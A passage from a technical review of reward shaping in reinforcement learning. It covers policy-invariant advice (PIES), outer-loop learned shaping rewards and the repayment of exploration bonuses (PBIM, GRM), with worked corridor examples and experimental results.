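| From cell 2 | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.65 | −0.95 | −1.14 | −1.22 |
| From cell 3 | −0.29 | −0.84 | −0.97 | −1.00 | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The corrected agent began to find the best route at about episode 50, when the changes had become small. For an agent that always takes this route, the potentials should settle at −1.39, −1.3 and −1, so the potential for cell 1 was still some distance from its final value.

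This matters because the advice can affect the agent only until both tables settle, and during that time the correction works against the advice. Once the tables have settled, adding Φₜ to the shaped Q-value gives the original Q-value, so the advice no longer has any effect. By the same arithmetic, bad advice should at first steer the corrected agent away from the moves the advice rewards, so the agent's success with the bad expert is weak evidence that it copes well with misleading advice in general.

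### PIES: advice that affects only the choice of action

The second repair keeps the expert's reward out of the task reward. A PIES agent learns Φ as a DPBA agent does, but it learns Q with ordinary Sarsa from the task reward alone. There is no shaping reward. The advice enters only when the agent acts greedily, by choosing the action with the largest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

Since advised actions have negative potentials, subtracting Φ makes the agent more likely to choose them. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. With C = 50, the advice has no influence after 50 episodes, and the agent stops updating Φ.

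With ξ = 1 and settled tables, PIES maximises Q − Φ, which is the same as the shaped Q-value in DPBA. DPBA stores this value in one table, whereas PIES stores its two parts separately and can therefore remove the advice without unlearning anything. In cell 3 of the small grid, with the values from the first table, finishing has a value of 1 under PIES and stepping back has a value of 0.09 + ξ, so the agent prefers to step back as long as ξ is above 0.91. With C = 50, that would be the first five episodes. In practice it takes longer, because Q also starts at zero and has to be learned.

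The scale of the advice matters too. If the expert gave a reward of 10 instead of 1 for each move away from the goal, stepping back would look better until ξ fell below 0.091, which takes 46 of the 50 episodes. Unlike a fixed potential over states, PIES protects the agent only once ξ is small relative to the advice.

Behboudian and colleagues tested the method with several values of C in the small grid and in three larger tasks. In the larger tasks, they used only good advice.

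| Task | Advice | Values of C tried | Best C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-by-2 grid | Bad | 5, 10, 20, 50 | 5 |
| 2-by-2 grid | Good | 5, 10, 20, 50 | 50 |
| 20-by-20 grid | Good | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 100 |
| Cart-pole | Good | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 200 |
| Mountain Car | Good | 200, 300, 400, 500 | 500 |

In the small grid, the PIES agent found the best route even with bad advice. With good advice it learned only slightly faster than plain Sarsa, because Sarsa needs very few episodes there. In the three larger tasks, PIES learned faster than both plain Sarsa and corrected DPBA. These comparisons leave out the original DPBA, so we can't tell from them whether PIES learns more slowly than it does.

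The journal version adds Mountain Car and a comparison of decay speeds in the small grid. With good advice, the choice of C made almost no difference. With bad advice, the agent converged soon after the weight reached zero, even with the worst choice, C = 50. Behboudian and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust to long-lasting bad advice, but the task had only three cells and a goal. In a large task, an agent that follows bad advice for hundreds of episodes may see little of the useful part of the environment before the advice ends.

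The basic idea was not new, as the journal version acknowledges. Knox and Stone had earlier trained a model of a person's feedback and compared several ways of combining it with the task reward. Using the model only to bias the choice of action worked best in their first study, and in a later study it and a closely related method worked best. They concluded that human advice should influence exploration directly and leave the reward and the value function alone. Their model predicts only the immediate feedback for an action, while PIES learns the long-run value of following the advice.

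### A guarantee that comes from switching the advice off

The journal version also explains why PIES preserves the optimal policy. Sarsa converges to the optimal Q-values if the agent keeps trying every action and its choices become greedy in the limit. PIES doesn't change the Sarsa update, and the weight on the advice reaches zero, so the usual proof applies.

That proof is sound, but it covers only the agent's behaviour after the advice has gone, when PIES is an ordinary Sarsa agent that keeps what it learned while advised. Any bias in the choice of actions would have the same guarantee if it faded to zero and left enough exploration afterwards, so the proof shows very little about the advice itself. Potential-based shaping over states has a stronger guarantee, because the best policy stays the same even if the agent receives the shaping reward forever.

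Forbes, Wang and colleagues make this objection in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) and show where it may matter in practice. They used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with such sparse rewards that an agent needs an exploration bonus to score consistently. The bonus came from random network distillation, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. They reduced its weight by 1/15,000 at each training iteration, so it reached zero halfway through training.

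The agent did well at first, but as the weight approached zero, its score dropped rapidly and never recovered. Over 20 runs it finished below an agent that kept the full bonus throughout, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Forbes and colleagues suspect that even the good start had little to do with PIES, because the shrinking weight may have passed through values that suit the game better than the default of 1. They conclude that PIES can preserve the optimal policy or make effective use of the bonus, but has difficulty doing both.

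Their version scales a bonus that is part of the reward the agent learns from, while the original 2020 method keeps the advice out of the reward. The result is therefore evidence about fading out a bonus in general, and an agent trained with the original PIES might have retained more of what it had learned. But in both versions, the guarantee of optimality in the limit is little help if the agent still needs guidance when the schedule ends.

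The schedule is also hard to choose. In the small grid, the best C was ten times larger for good advice than for bad, and the designer usually doesn't know in advance which kind the agent is getting. Behboudian and colleagues chose their values by running the whole experiment for each candidate and keeping the best. They suggest that future work could learn ξ during training, based on how good the advice turns out to be, perhaps separately for different parts of the state space.

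## 2018–2023: shaping tuned by an outer learning loop

Behboudian and colleagues searched for the best decay speed with a simple outer loop, in which one procedure trains the agent while a second changes the shaping and compares the results. From 2018, several groups used gradients instead of trial and error, so that the outer loop could adjust an entire neural network during training.

The problem has two levels. Write θ for the parameters of the agent's policy and η for everything the outer loop can change about the shaping. The inner learner trains on task reward plus shaping and arrives at a policy θ(η). The outer loop then looks for

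the η that maximises J(θ(η)),

where J is the expected return from the task reward alone. The idea of judging an extra reward by the policy it produces is older. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, trace it to a 2010 framework for "optimal rewards", which searched exhaustively through candidate reward functions. A later gradient method worked only for agents that plan by looking ahead in a model. Their own contribution is a gradient for agents that learn.

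### Differentiating one policy update

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. If the agent took action a in state s, one update is

θ' = θ + α G ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s),

where π_θ(a|s) is the probability of the action and G is the return from that point, including the learned extra reward. The new policy θ' therefore depends on η through G, and the chain rule gives

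∇_η J = ∇_θ' J × ∇_η θ'.

The first factor measures how the task return changes with the new policy, and the second measures how the new policy changes with the extra reward.

Take room B in the corridor, where going forward is worth 9 and going back 7.29. Let the policy have a single parameter θ, with the probability of going forward p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and start at θ = 0, so p = 0.5. The outer loop can add a reward η to going forward. With α = 1 and an average over both actions instead of a single sample, the inner update is

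θ' = p(1 − p)(1.71 + η) = 0.25 × (1.71 + η).

With η = 0, θ' is about 0.43 and p rises to 0.605. θ' increases with η at a rate of 0.25. The task return from B is 7.29 + 1.71p, so it increases with θ' at a rate of 1.71 × 0.605 × 0.395, or about 0.41. The outer gradient is the product of these two rates, about 0.10. Because it is positive, the outer loop increases the reward for going forward, and the next inner update moves the policy further in that direction.

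The first factor should be measured with the new policy, which would require a second batch of experience for every update. Zheng and colleagues instead reuse the first batch and use importance sampling to correct for the difference between the policies, reweighting each action by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take it.

The first factor in the formula is proportional to the task return, so the outer gradient is zero until some episode reaches G. In a corridor of a thousand rooms, the outer loop would learn nothing until the agent had found the goal on its own. The methods can improve the use of task reward that the agent already finds, but the agent needs some other way to reach that reward first.

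### A learned reward with no potential behind it

Zheng and colleagues compute the extra reward with a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a number between −1 and 1. The output does not have to be a potential difference, and they argue that this freedom is useful. A real agent has limited memory, computation and data, so it may never reach the theoretically optimal policy. A reward that changes the optimal policy could then lead the agent to a better policy than it would otherwise reach.

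Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps each, against the same learner without the extra reward. The agents with a learned reward scored higher in all 15 games, and by more than ten percent in nine. In all but two games, they also beat an agent that received a constant bonus for staying alive. The comparison favours the new method, however, because its reported result for each game is the best of up to 24 settings, while the plain learner kept its default settings.

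The second experiment did not have this bias. It used five simulated robots that received their task reward only every 20 steps, with no tuning for individual robots, and averaged ten runs. The learned reward clearly helped in four cases and made the agent worse in the fifth, a four-legged robot called Ant. In three of the five tasks, the agent did about as well when it trained on the learned reward alone. The learned reward can therefore replace the task reward, but the agent's behaviour then depends entirely on the outer loop having learned it correctly.

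### Learning how far to trust a given reward

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, give the outer loop a narrower job. The designer supplies a shaping reward f, possibly a bad one, and the outer loop learns a weight z for each state and action. The agent trains on

r + z_η(s, a) f(s, a).

In the corridor, a bonus of 4 for every forward move made it best to shuttle between rooms forever. Any weight below about 0.67 leaves the straight walk optimal. But if the inner learner always finished with the best fixed route, the task return would be 8.1 for every weight below 0.67 and 0 for every weight above it, so the outer loop would have no slope to follow. The gradient formula of Hu and colleagues therefore assumes that the policy changes smoothly with the weights, which is possible when the policy chooses actions at random with probabilities that change gradually.

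They estimate that response in three ways, which have very different computing requirements. Here n is the number of policy parameters, m is the number of weight parameters and N is the batch size.

| Approximation | How the weights affect the policy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit mapping | The policy receives the weight as an additional input, and the gradient passes through that input | Grows with m |
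| Meta-gradient | The gradient passes through the latest update, as in the corridor example | Grows with N(n + m) |
| Incremental meta-gradient | The gradient also includes the effect of the weights on earlier updates | Grows with Nn³ |

For a policy with 5,000 parameters, n³ is 125 billion, so Hu and colleagues suggest approximating or omitting the term that takes the most computation. All three versions collect task rewards in a second run, using the updated policy, whereas Zheng and colleagues reuse the first batch.

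The main experiments used cart-pole, with a penalty of 1 when the pole fell, episodes of at most 200 steps and 20 runs per method. The helpful shaping reward was 0.1 for pushing in the direction the pole leaned. In the version with two possible pushes, the unshaped learner reached about 170 steps, while all the shaping methods reached nearly 200. In the version with continuously variable force, two of the outer loops raised the average shaping weight from 1, one to 1.5 and the other to 1.8.

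They then gave the agent a penalty of 0.1 whenever the pole moved closer to upright. Adding the penalty directly kept performance low throughout, and so did turning it into a potential with DPBA. DPBA's failure fits the 2020 finding that it can change the optimal policy, though a finite run cannot show what the agent would eventually learn. With variable force, the explicit-mapping version reached about 130 steps and the two meta-gradient versions about 180, roughly the same as the unshaped learner. The outer loops had made the weights negative, which turned the penalty into a reward. A new agent that started with these weights learned faster than the unshaped learner and ended with a better policy.

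Random shaping rewards between −1 and 1 were harder to neutralise. With two possible pushes, all three versions reached about 150 steps, better than the other shaping methods but below the 170 the learner reached without shaping. The outer loop therefore had not learned to ignore the random rewards completely.

A simpler baseline with one weight for all states learned faster than any of the three new versions when the shaping reward was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere. Separate weights helped only when Hu and colleagues made the reward helpful if the pole leaned right and harmful if it leaned left. An outer loop with more parameters than the problem requires has to estimate them from the same amount of experience.

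### Differentiating the end of training

An outer loop that looks only one update ahead may undervalue a reward whose benefit appears later. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) criticize earlier methods for this and instead differentiate the policy the inner learner converges to. Their method, BARFI, builds one reward from a freely learned function of state and action, the task reward with a learned weight, and the designer's auxiliary reward with another learned weight.

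Let Δ(θ, η) be the average policy update. Once the inner learner has settled, Δ is zero. If η changes a little, θ has to change too, so that Δ remains zero at the new settling point. Differentiating both sides gives

∂Δ/∂η + ∂Δ/∂θ × dθ/dη = 0, so dθ/dη = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ × ∂Δ/∂η.

This is called an implicit gradient, because the calculation does not need a record of the steps that led to the final policy. Suppose that in room B a penalty with a strength of 0.1 pulls θ back towards zero, so that the learner settles at a finite value. The update is then p(1 − p)(1.71 + η) − 0.1θ. With η = 0, it is zero at θ ≈ 1.92, where the agent goes forward 87% of the time. The update's derivatives there are about −0.24 with respect to θ and 0.11 with respect to η, so the settled θ rises at a rate of 0.46 as η increases, compared with 0.25 in the calculation after one update.

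With many parameters, ∂Δ/∂θ is a large matrix. BARFI approximates the effect of its inverse without storing it, so time and memory grow only in proportion to the number of parameters. The derivation assumes that the inner learner converges and that the inverse exists. Gupta and colleagues add regularisation to make both more likely, and start each round of inner training from the previous round's policy to save time.

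The outer loop also adjusts the inner learner's discount factor, and the outer objective penalises high values. A low discount factor makes the learner short-sighted, so the penalty favours rewards that signal a good action soon after the agent takes it. Laud's preference for a short reward horizon is similar.

The table shows their results. Cart-pole episodes last up to 500 steps, and in Mountain Car a score close to 1 is best.

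| Method | Cart-pole, helpful reward | Cart-pole, misleading reward | Mountain Car, helpful reward | Mountain Car, partly helpful reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Auxiliary reward simply added | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Auxiliary reward used as a potential | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI was the only method that did well in all four settings. When the auxiliary reward was helpful, adding it directly worked just as well, so the outer loop mainly protected against a bad reward. In a separate grid test, the designer's bonus of 50 for entering the centre square led agents to circle there instead of collecting 100 at the goal, and BARFI learned a weight that turned the bonus into a penalty.

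The bottom row gives little evidence about potentials over states. In at least three of the settings, the auxiliary reward depended on the action, and Gupta and colleagues used it directly as Φ(s, a). Harutyunyan and colleagues had shown in 2015 that such a potential penalises the actions it is meant to encourage, which would explain why helpful advice failed and misleading advice reached a perfect score. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan had published a way to build potentials from action-dependent rewards in 2003, although Gupta and colleagues say that there is no prescribed way to do so.

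### What an outer loop can learn about a potential

In the same paper, Gupta and colleagues prove a result that matters more for changing potentials: a potential over states leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the return after every action in s, and increasing the probability of one action decreases the total probability of the others by the same amount, so the effects of Φ(s) cancel. In room B, the average update depends only on the difference of 1.71 between the two actions, whatever the potential.

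This limits the outer loop, because the chain rule multiplies its gradient by the derivative of the policy with respect to η. That derivative is zero when η is a potential over states, the inner learner uses complete returns, and the update is an exact expectation. The outer gradient then favors no potential over any other.

When the learner updates from individual episodes, the potential still affects the noise in the updates. It acts as a baseline, a quantity the learner subtracts from the return to reduce the variance of the updates without changing their average. Gupta and colleagues show with a one-step example that an overly optimistic potential can increase the variance. If we treat the two values in room B as one-step rewards and the agent takes each action half the time, any Φ(B) between 0 and about 16.3 reduces the variance, while a higher one increases it. Value-based learners,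 which build each estimate on other estimates, can benefit more because a good potential can supply information that has not yet spread back from the goal.

### A potential learned from related tasks

*Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) uses such a value-based learner. Its outer loop trains one network on many related tasks, rather than maximising the task return directly, so that the network can quickly estimate the values of a new task. The method uses those values as the potential.

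They choose the optimal value function V* as the target for a reason already visible in the corridor. With Φ = V*, the average shaped reward for taking action a in state s is

E[r + γV*(s')] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − maxₐ′ Q*(s, a'),

where Q* gives the Q-values under an optimal policy. The pattern from the corridor, zero for the best action and a negative reward for any other, therefore holds on average in every task. Zou and colleagues call this potential optimal for credit assignment and learning efficiency. Their proof establishes the property of the immediate reward, but it doesn't measure how many moves any particular algorithm would save.

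The network has two outputs, a value V(s) and an advantage A(s, a) that measures how good each action is relative to the others. In each round, the outer loop samples several tasks and, for each one, adapts a copy of the shared network with one Q-learning step. It then updates the shared network to reduce the squared difference between its Q-values and those of the adapted copies. This is a form of meta-learning, which means training on many tasks to learn new ones faster.

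On a new task, the agent can use V as a fixed potential. The 1999 theorem then applies, whatever the quality of V, and the new agent may use a different learning algorithm or even a different set of actions. Alternatively, the agent can keep adapting V while it learns A from shaped rewards. The error in its estimate of A is then

r + γV(s') − V(s) + γ maxₐ′ A(s', a') − A(s, a).

Grouping each V with its A, and writing Q = V + A, turns this into

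r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s', a') − Q(s, a),

which is the ordinary Q-learning error on the original task. The changing potential has dropped out, just as it does when a tabular learner adds the current potential back to every entry. Zou and colleagues use this to prove that the adaptive version still optimises for the right policy. The proof treats each update separately and assumes that A has finished learning before V moves, whereas their algorithm alternates single steps of the two, so it does not establish that the alternation converges.

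They tested the method on cart-pole with pole lengths drawn at random between 0.25 and 5. After 500 rounds of training on ten tasks each, the adaptive version reached the maximum of 200 steps on new tasks after four gradient steps. An agent that adapted without shaping from the same network needed eight. The fixed version also helped a newly initialised learner, even one that controlled the force continuously, although the outer loop had trained with only two possible pushes. Results on random grid mazes, with and without obstacles, were similar. These comparisons leave out the outer loop's training, which used 5,000 task samples for cart-pole. The method therefore saves training overall only if it is used on enough new tasks to make up for those samples.

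*HMRL* (2020) extends the idea to tasks in different environments. It maps each environment's states into a shared representation and learns a potential over it. *HMRL* claims that the optimal policy stays the same because, within any one environment, the mapping and potential together are still a function of the state.

### Where the guarantee comes from

A learned potential that meets the conditions of the 2012 proof leaves the optimal policy unchanged, however badly the outer loop performs. If the outer loop changes the potential only between complete inner runs, the 1999 theorem is enough to guarantee this.

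A learned weight or reward has no such protection. In the corridor, if the outer loop settles on a weight of 0.8 for the forward bonus, shuttling becomes optimal, and more inner training makes the problem worse. Whether the outer loop corrects the weight depends on the outer gradient, which is estimated from a limited number of episodes.

| Method | What the outer loop learns | What protects the optimal policy | Main extra cost |
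|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | A reward for each state and action | Only the outer optimisation | An additional reward network and value network, and a search over settings |
| Zou and colleagues | A potential shared by related tasks | The potential form | Training on many tasks beforehand |
| Hu and colleagues | A weight on a given shaping reward | Only the outer optimisation | A second batch of experience for every outer step |
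| Gupta and colleagues | A blend of task reward, auxiliary reward and a free term | Only the outer optimisation | Inner training to convergence and an approximate matrix inverse |

Because these rewards lack a guarantee, they can also do things that a potential over states cannot. Many policy-gradient algorithms leave out a discount factor that the exact gradient includes, which biases their updates. Gupta and colleagues prove that a reward and discount exist that would make the biased update equal to the exact one, but they do not prove that BARFI finds them. A potential cannot provide this correction because it does not change the average update.

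Bahrpeyma's 2026 review still lists outer-loop shaping as a separate family from potentials that come from the agent's value estimates. Zou and colleagues' adaptive version belongs to both, since its potential is the value output of the network that is learning the task. Later methods take potentials from the agent's own values without an outer loop, which avoids training on other tasks but also gives up the head start that those tasks provide.

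## 2024: exploration bonuses paid back within the episode

Outer loops can only work with task reward that the agent has already found. To find it, the agent may need an exploration bonus, or intrinsic reward. This is extra reward that the agent's own program computes for novelty or surprise, without knowing the task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual form, task reward plus a weight times the bonus, and warns that a bonus that never fades may bias the trained policy away from the optimal one. In 2024, Forbes and colleagues proposed a way to keep the bonus throughout training without changing the optimal policy. Their method gives the agent its bonuses as usual, then deducts them all, with interest, before the episode ends.

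### Bonuses for novelty and surprise

The simplest bonus gives an agent α/n when it enters state s for the nth time, where α sets the size of the bonus. In large environments, where an agent rarely sees exactly the same situation twice, a pseudo-count replaces n. It is inferred from how much a predictor's probability for an observation rises after one more update on that observation.

Other bonuses are based on prediction error. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (2017) trains a network to predict what happens next and rewards the agent for that network's errors. Random network distillation, used in the Montezuma's Revenge test of fading bonuses, trains one network to imitate the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The bonus is the size of the imitation error, which is large in unfamiliar situations.

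These bonuses all depend on more than the current state. A count bonus for room B is α on the first visit and α/2 on the second, and a prediction-error bonus depends on everything the network has trained on so far. The potential-based methods covered above can't convert such a bonus safely. For example, DPBA's potentials can't converge if the reward keeps changing.

Simply adding the bonus to the reward can change the best policy. In the four-room corridor with γ = 0.9, suppose the agent earns a bonus of α/n when it enters a room for its nth visit, with the start counting as the first visit to A. Walking straight through earns bonuses worth 2.71α. Stepping back from B to A once earns 3.24α, because the agent also gets half-bonuses for its second visits to A and B. The step back reduces the task reward by 1.54, so it gives a higher total once α exceeds about 2.9.

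The best-known failure of this kind is the "noisy TV" problem. In a 2018 experiment, researchers put a screen showing random images into a simulated maze. An agent with a prediction-error bonus stayed in front of the screen because it could never learn to predict the images.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that a bonus can work against exploration. Their agent starts a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. It must choose permanently between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the machine's display off. Play keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows. Watching the display teaches the agent nothing about the alarm, but it produces more varied observations. With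 a count-based bonus, every policy that maximises the total bonus over 64 or more steps chooses play. The same is true of a bonus for surprising observations, at any discount factor between 0 and 1. The agents receive no task reward, so the result concerns the bonuses alone.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proves that any bonus that is a non-negative function of the observations so far is harmless in a task where the agent reproduces a dictated sequence. An agent that gets more of the sequence right never collects less bonus, so the policies that are best for the task also collect the most bonus, whatever its weight. But a proof like this relies on the structure of one task, and designers usually use bonuses when they know little about the task.

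### Repaying everything on the last step

The first repayment method comes from Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. They call it Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM). It starts from the fact that any sequence of rewards already has the potential form. Write Fₜ for the bonus on move t and Uₜ for the discounted sum of the bonuses from move t to the end of the episode:

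Uₜ = Fₜ + γFₜ₊₁ + γ²Fₜ₊₂ + …

Then Fₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁. With the potential Φₜ = −Uₜ, this becomes

Fₜ = γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ.

The potential is the negative of the bonus still to come. Nobody can know it in advance, but the program never has to compute it, because the difference between two successive potentials is the bonus the agent has just earned.

This rewriting protects nothing yet. The sum of the shaping rewards still leaves −Φ₀ = U₀, the total bonus of the episode, and that depends on what the agent does. The usual remedy of setting the terminal potential to zero doesn't help here, because the trouble is in the starting potential. Forbes and colleagues therefore choose a terminal potential that cancels it. For an episode of N moves,

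Φ_N = −U₀/γᴺ.

The agent receives its bonuses normally until the last step of the episode. At that step, the program subtracts all of them, each increased to offset the discounting since the agent earned it.

Suppose the agent walks straight to G and earns bonuses of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 on its three moves. On the last move, the program subtracts 1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9 + 0.2 = 1.990, which leaves a net bonus of 0.2 − 1.990 = −1.790 for that move. The discounted total of the bonuses is 1 + 0.45 − 0.81 × 1.790 = 0. The discounted bonuses also total zero on every other path to the end of an episode, so the straight walk is still worth 8.1 and the walk with one step back is still worth 6.56.

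The agent also has to choose correctly in the middle of an episode. When it arrives in B, it has received a bonus of 1. Whatever it does next, its remaining shaping rewards add up to −1/0.9 = −1.11, which cancels that bonus after discounting. Going forward is worth 9 − 1.11 = 7.89 and going back is worth 7.29 − 1.11 = 6.18, so going forward is still better by 1.71.

This argument assumes that bonuses are what Forbes and colleagues call "future-agnostic", meaning that they don't depend on actions the agent takes after earning them. Otherwise, the agent's later actions can change how much is deducted. Suppose a program grants a bonus of 2 for the first entry into B, but only if the agent goes forward from there. In B, going forward then leads to a deduction of 2/0.9 = 2.22, and going back leads to none. Going forward is worth 9 − 2.22 = 6.78, less than the 7.29 for going back. Bonuses based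 on counts and prediction errors meet the assumption. Empowerment, which rewards an agent for being in places where its actions strongly influence what it will observe, generally does not.

The episode also has to end, because an agent that could wander forever would keep its bonuses. The method must cancel them when a time limit ends the episode, just as it does when the agent reaches the goal. Bahrpeyma therefore lists the guarantee as valid only for episodic tasks.

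### Why a late repayment might help, and a correction for its side effect

PBIM cancels every exploration bonus by the end of the episode, so an agent that has learned this has no reason to pursue one. Forbes and colleagues rely on the agent learning it late, so that it keeps exploring in the meantime. PBIM therefore lengthens the reward horizon, which Laud wanted to shorten, but only for learning that the bonuses cancel. The method speeds up learning only while the agent's value estimates are wrong about this cancellation.

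Most exploration bonuses are positive, so subtracting them at the end of the episode gives the agent small gains throughout and a large loss at the end. The agent may learn that states near the end of an episode are bad, even though in a task with a goal, those are the states it should be heading towards. The theorem implies that a perfect learner would correct this, but the correction takes time.

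The normalised variant subtracts a running mean F̄ of past bonuses from every bonus except the last, then repays the adjusted amounts at the last step. In the example, with F̄ = 0.5, the first two payments are 0.5 and 0, and the last is −0.5/0.81 = −0.617, so the discounted total is again zero. The adjusted bonuses average about zero, so the repayment does too.

With either variant, an agent can reach the same room with different amounts of bonus still to be subtracted, depending on how it got there. If it tried one action mostly when that amount was large, a table with one row per room makes the action look worse than it is, just as out-of-date potentials can.

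### Choosing when to repay

Later in 2024, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, turned the last-step repayment into one case of a larger family, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM). The designer chooses a matching function m(t, i), which gives the share of the bonus from move i that the agent repays on move t. The agent then receives

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ γⁱ⁻ᵗ Fᵢ m(t, i),

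where the sum runs over all moves i up to and including t. The factor γⁱ⁻ᵗ is at least 1 and acts as the interest. The matching function has to meet two conditions:

- The shares for each bonus add up to 1 by the end of the episode, so the agent repays every bonus in full.
- m(t, i) = 0 whenever i is later than t, so the agent never repays a bonus before earning it.

If these conditions hold and the bonus is future-agnostic, the sum of future bonuses and deductions at any step depends only on past bonuses, so the best action stays the same. Subtracting each bonus immediately is allowed but useless, since the agent then receives no net bonus. Subtracting all the bonuses on the last step gives PBIM.

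Between these extremes, Forbes and colleagues study a fixed delay D. The agent repays each bonus D moves after earning it, or on the last move if that comes sooner. The table shows the payments in the three-move example.

| Move | Bonus | PBIM | PBIM, normalised with F̄ = 0.5 | GRM, D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B to C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.611 |
| C to G | 0.2 | −1.790 | −0.617 | −0.556 |
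| Discounted total | 1.612 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With D = 1, the shaping reward in the middle of an episode is Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁/γ. This is a changing potential of the 2012 kind. A state's potential on arrival is the bonus the agent earned for getting there, divided by γ, and the agent loses that same amount when it leaves. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) uses a related design, in which the bonus is the discounted difference between the potentials of two successive latent states (a network's internal descriptions of the situation). The paper gives a policy invariance theorem. If the network keeps learning, the theorem also requires that a state's potential have the same value when the agent leaves as when it arrived.

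### Whether the family includes every potential

Forbes and colleagues claim that GRM and potential-based shaping describe the same set of shaping rewards. They prove convincingly that every valid GRM reward has a potential. To prove the converse, they construct the bonus that would produce a given potential-based reward, dividing by 1 − m(t, t) on each move. This divides by zero on the last move, where m(t, t) must be 1 because the agent can only repay that move's bonus immediately.

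The claim holds only up to a constant for each starting state, which is enough for questions about policies. GRM's shaping rewards always have a discounted total of zero, whereas the fixed potentials of 2, 5 and 8 in the first corridor example gave −2, so no matching function can reproduce those rewards. Giving the agent an extra 2 on its first move makes the total zero, and using the new rewards as bonuses under PBIM then gives exactly the same sequence. The extra amount depends only on the starting state, so it doesn't affect any decision.

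The family also leaves open which matching function to use. Forbes and colleagues offer no general rule, only heuristics from their experiments.

### The key and the door

The main experiment in both papers uses DoorKey, a small grid world in which an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 for everything else, sees at most a 7-by-7 area in front of it, and has 640 steps per episode. The bonus is α/n, where n counts the agent's visits during the episode to its present position, with and without the key. The position comes from the simulator, so the bonus uses information that the agent might not see.

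Such a bonus can reward procrastination. An agent on a tile for the nth time that waits one step loses about 1 − γ of the goal reward and gains α/(n + 1). With γ = 0.995 and α = 0.025, the gain exceeds the loss during the first three visits. With the same γ and α = 0.02, it does so during the first two, and with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.005 it never does. The experiments used these three settings to vary how often the bonus leads the agent away from the best policy.

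The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method, using a network with memory. Each setting used 16 parallel workers for 10 million steps in total. The table gives results for the mildest and the most tempting settings. An agent counts as converged if none of its episodes timed out in the last 1,000 recorded points.

| Reward scheme | Steps per episode, α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | Steps before convergence, α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | Steps per episode, α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
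|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | did not converge | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 37.1 | did not converge | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 10 | 37.4 | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 36.8 | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 36.2 | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 36.9 | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

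In the tempting setting, agents with no bonus almost never reached the goal. Agents with the plain bonus reached it in about 62 steps, while those that repaid each bonus after one or ten moves took 36 to 38. Normalised PBIM converged about five times as fast as the plain bonus, but its agents still took 51 steps to reach the goal. The short route was the optimal policy in its shaped task, but the agents had not found it after 10 million training steps. PBIM without normalisation failed outright.

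The mild setting was less favourable to normalised PBIM, which converged after 1.67 million steps, compared with 1.46 million for the plain bonus and 2.95 million with no bonus. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the agent learned about the repayment before it had solved the task, and so stopped exploring too early.

A delay of ten moves was the most reliable choice, and normalising made little difference to it. A delay of one move was erratic. At α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, it failed without normalisation but worked with it. Forbes and colleagues explain this by arguing that where neighbouring places have similar bonuses, the agent receives about −F(1 − γ)/γ on every move. This small loss is largest where the bonus is largest, so it drives the agent away from novel places. But the loss is only half as large at γ = 0.995 as at 0.99, so the explanation must assume that the agent adds it up over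 a longer horizon. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it separately.

The papers report significance tests on the differences in episode length, but they describe no repeated training runs for DoorKey. The tests show that one trained group of workers outperformed another, which is weaker than showing that one method reliably outperforms another.

### Walking along a cliff

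The second task tests whether a useless bonus does harm. An agent walks from one end of a grid to the other along a cliff edge. The reward is −1 for an ordinary move, −100 for falling and 100 for reaching the goal. The best route takes 13 moves and earns 88. Tabular Q-learning solves this easily without a bonus. Forbes and colleagues added a random-network-distillation bonus multiplied by 1,000 and set the predictor's learning rate very low so that the bonus wouldn't fade. They averaged the results over ten runs.

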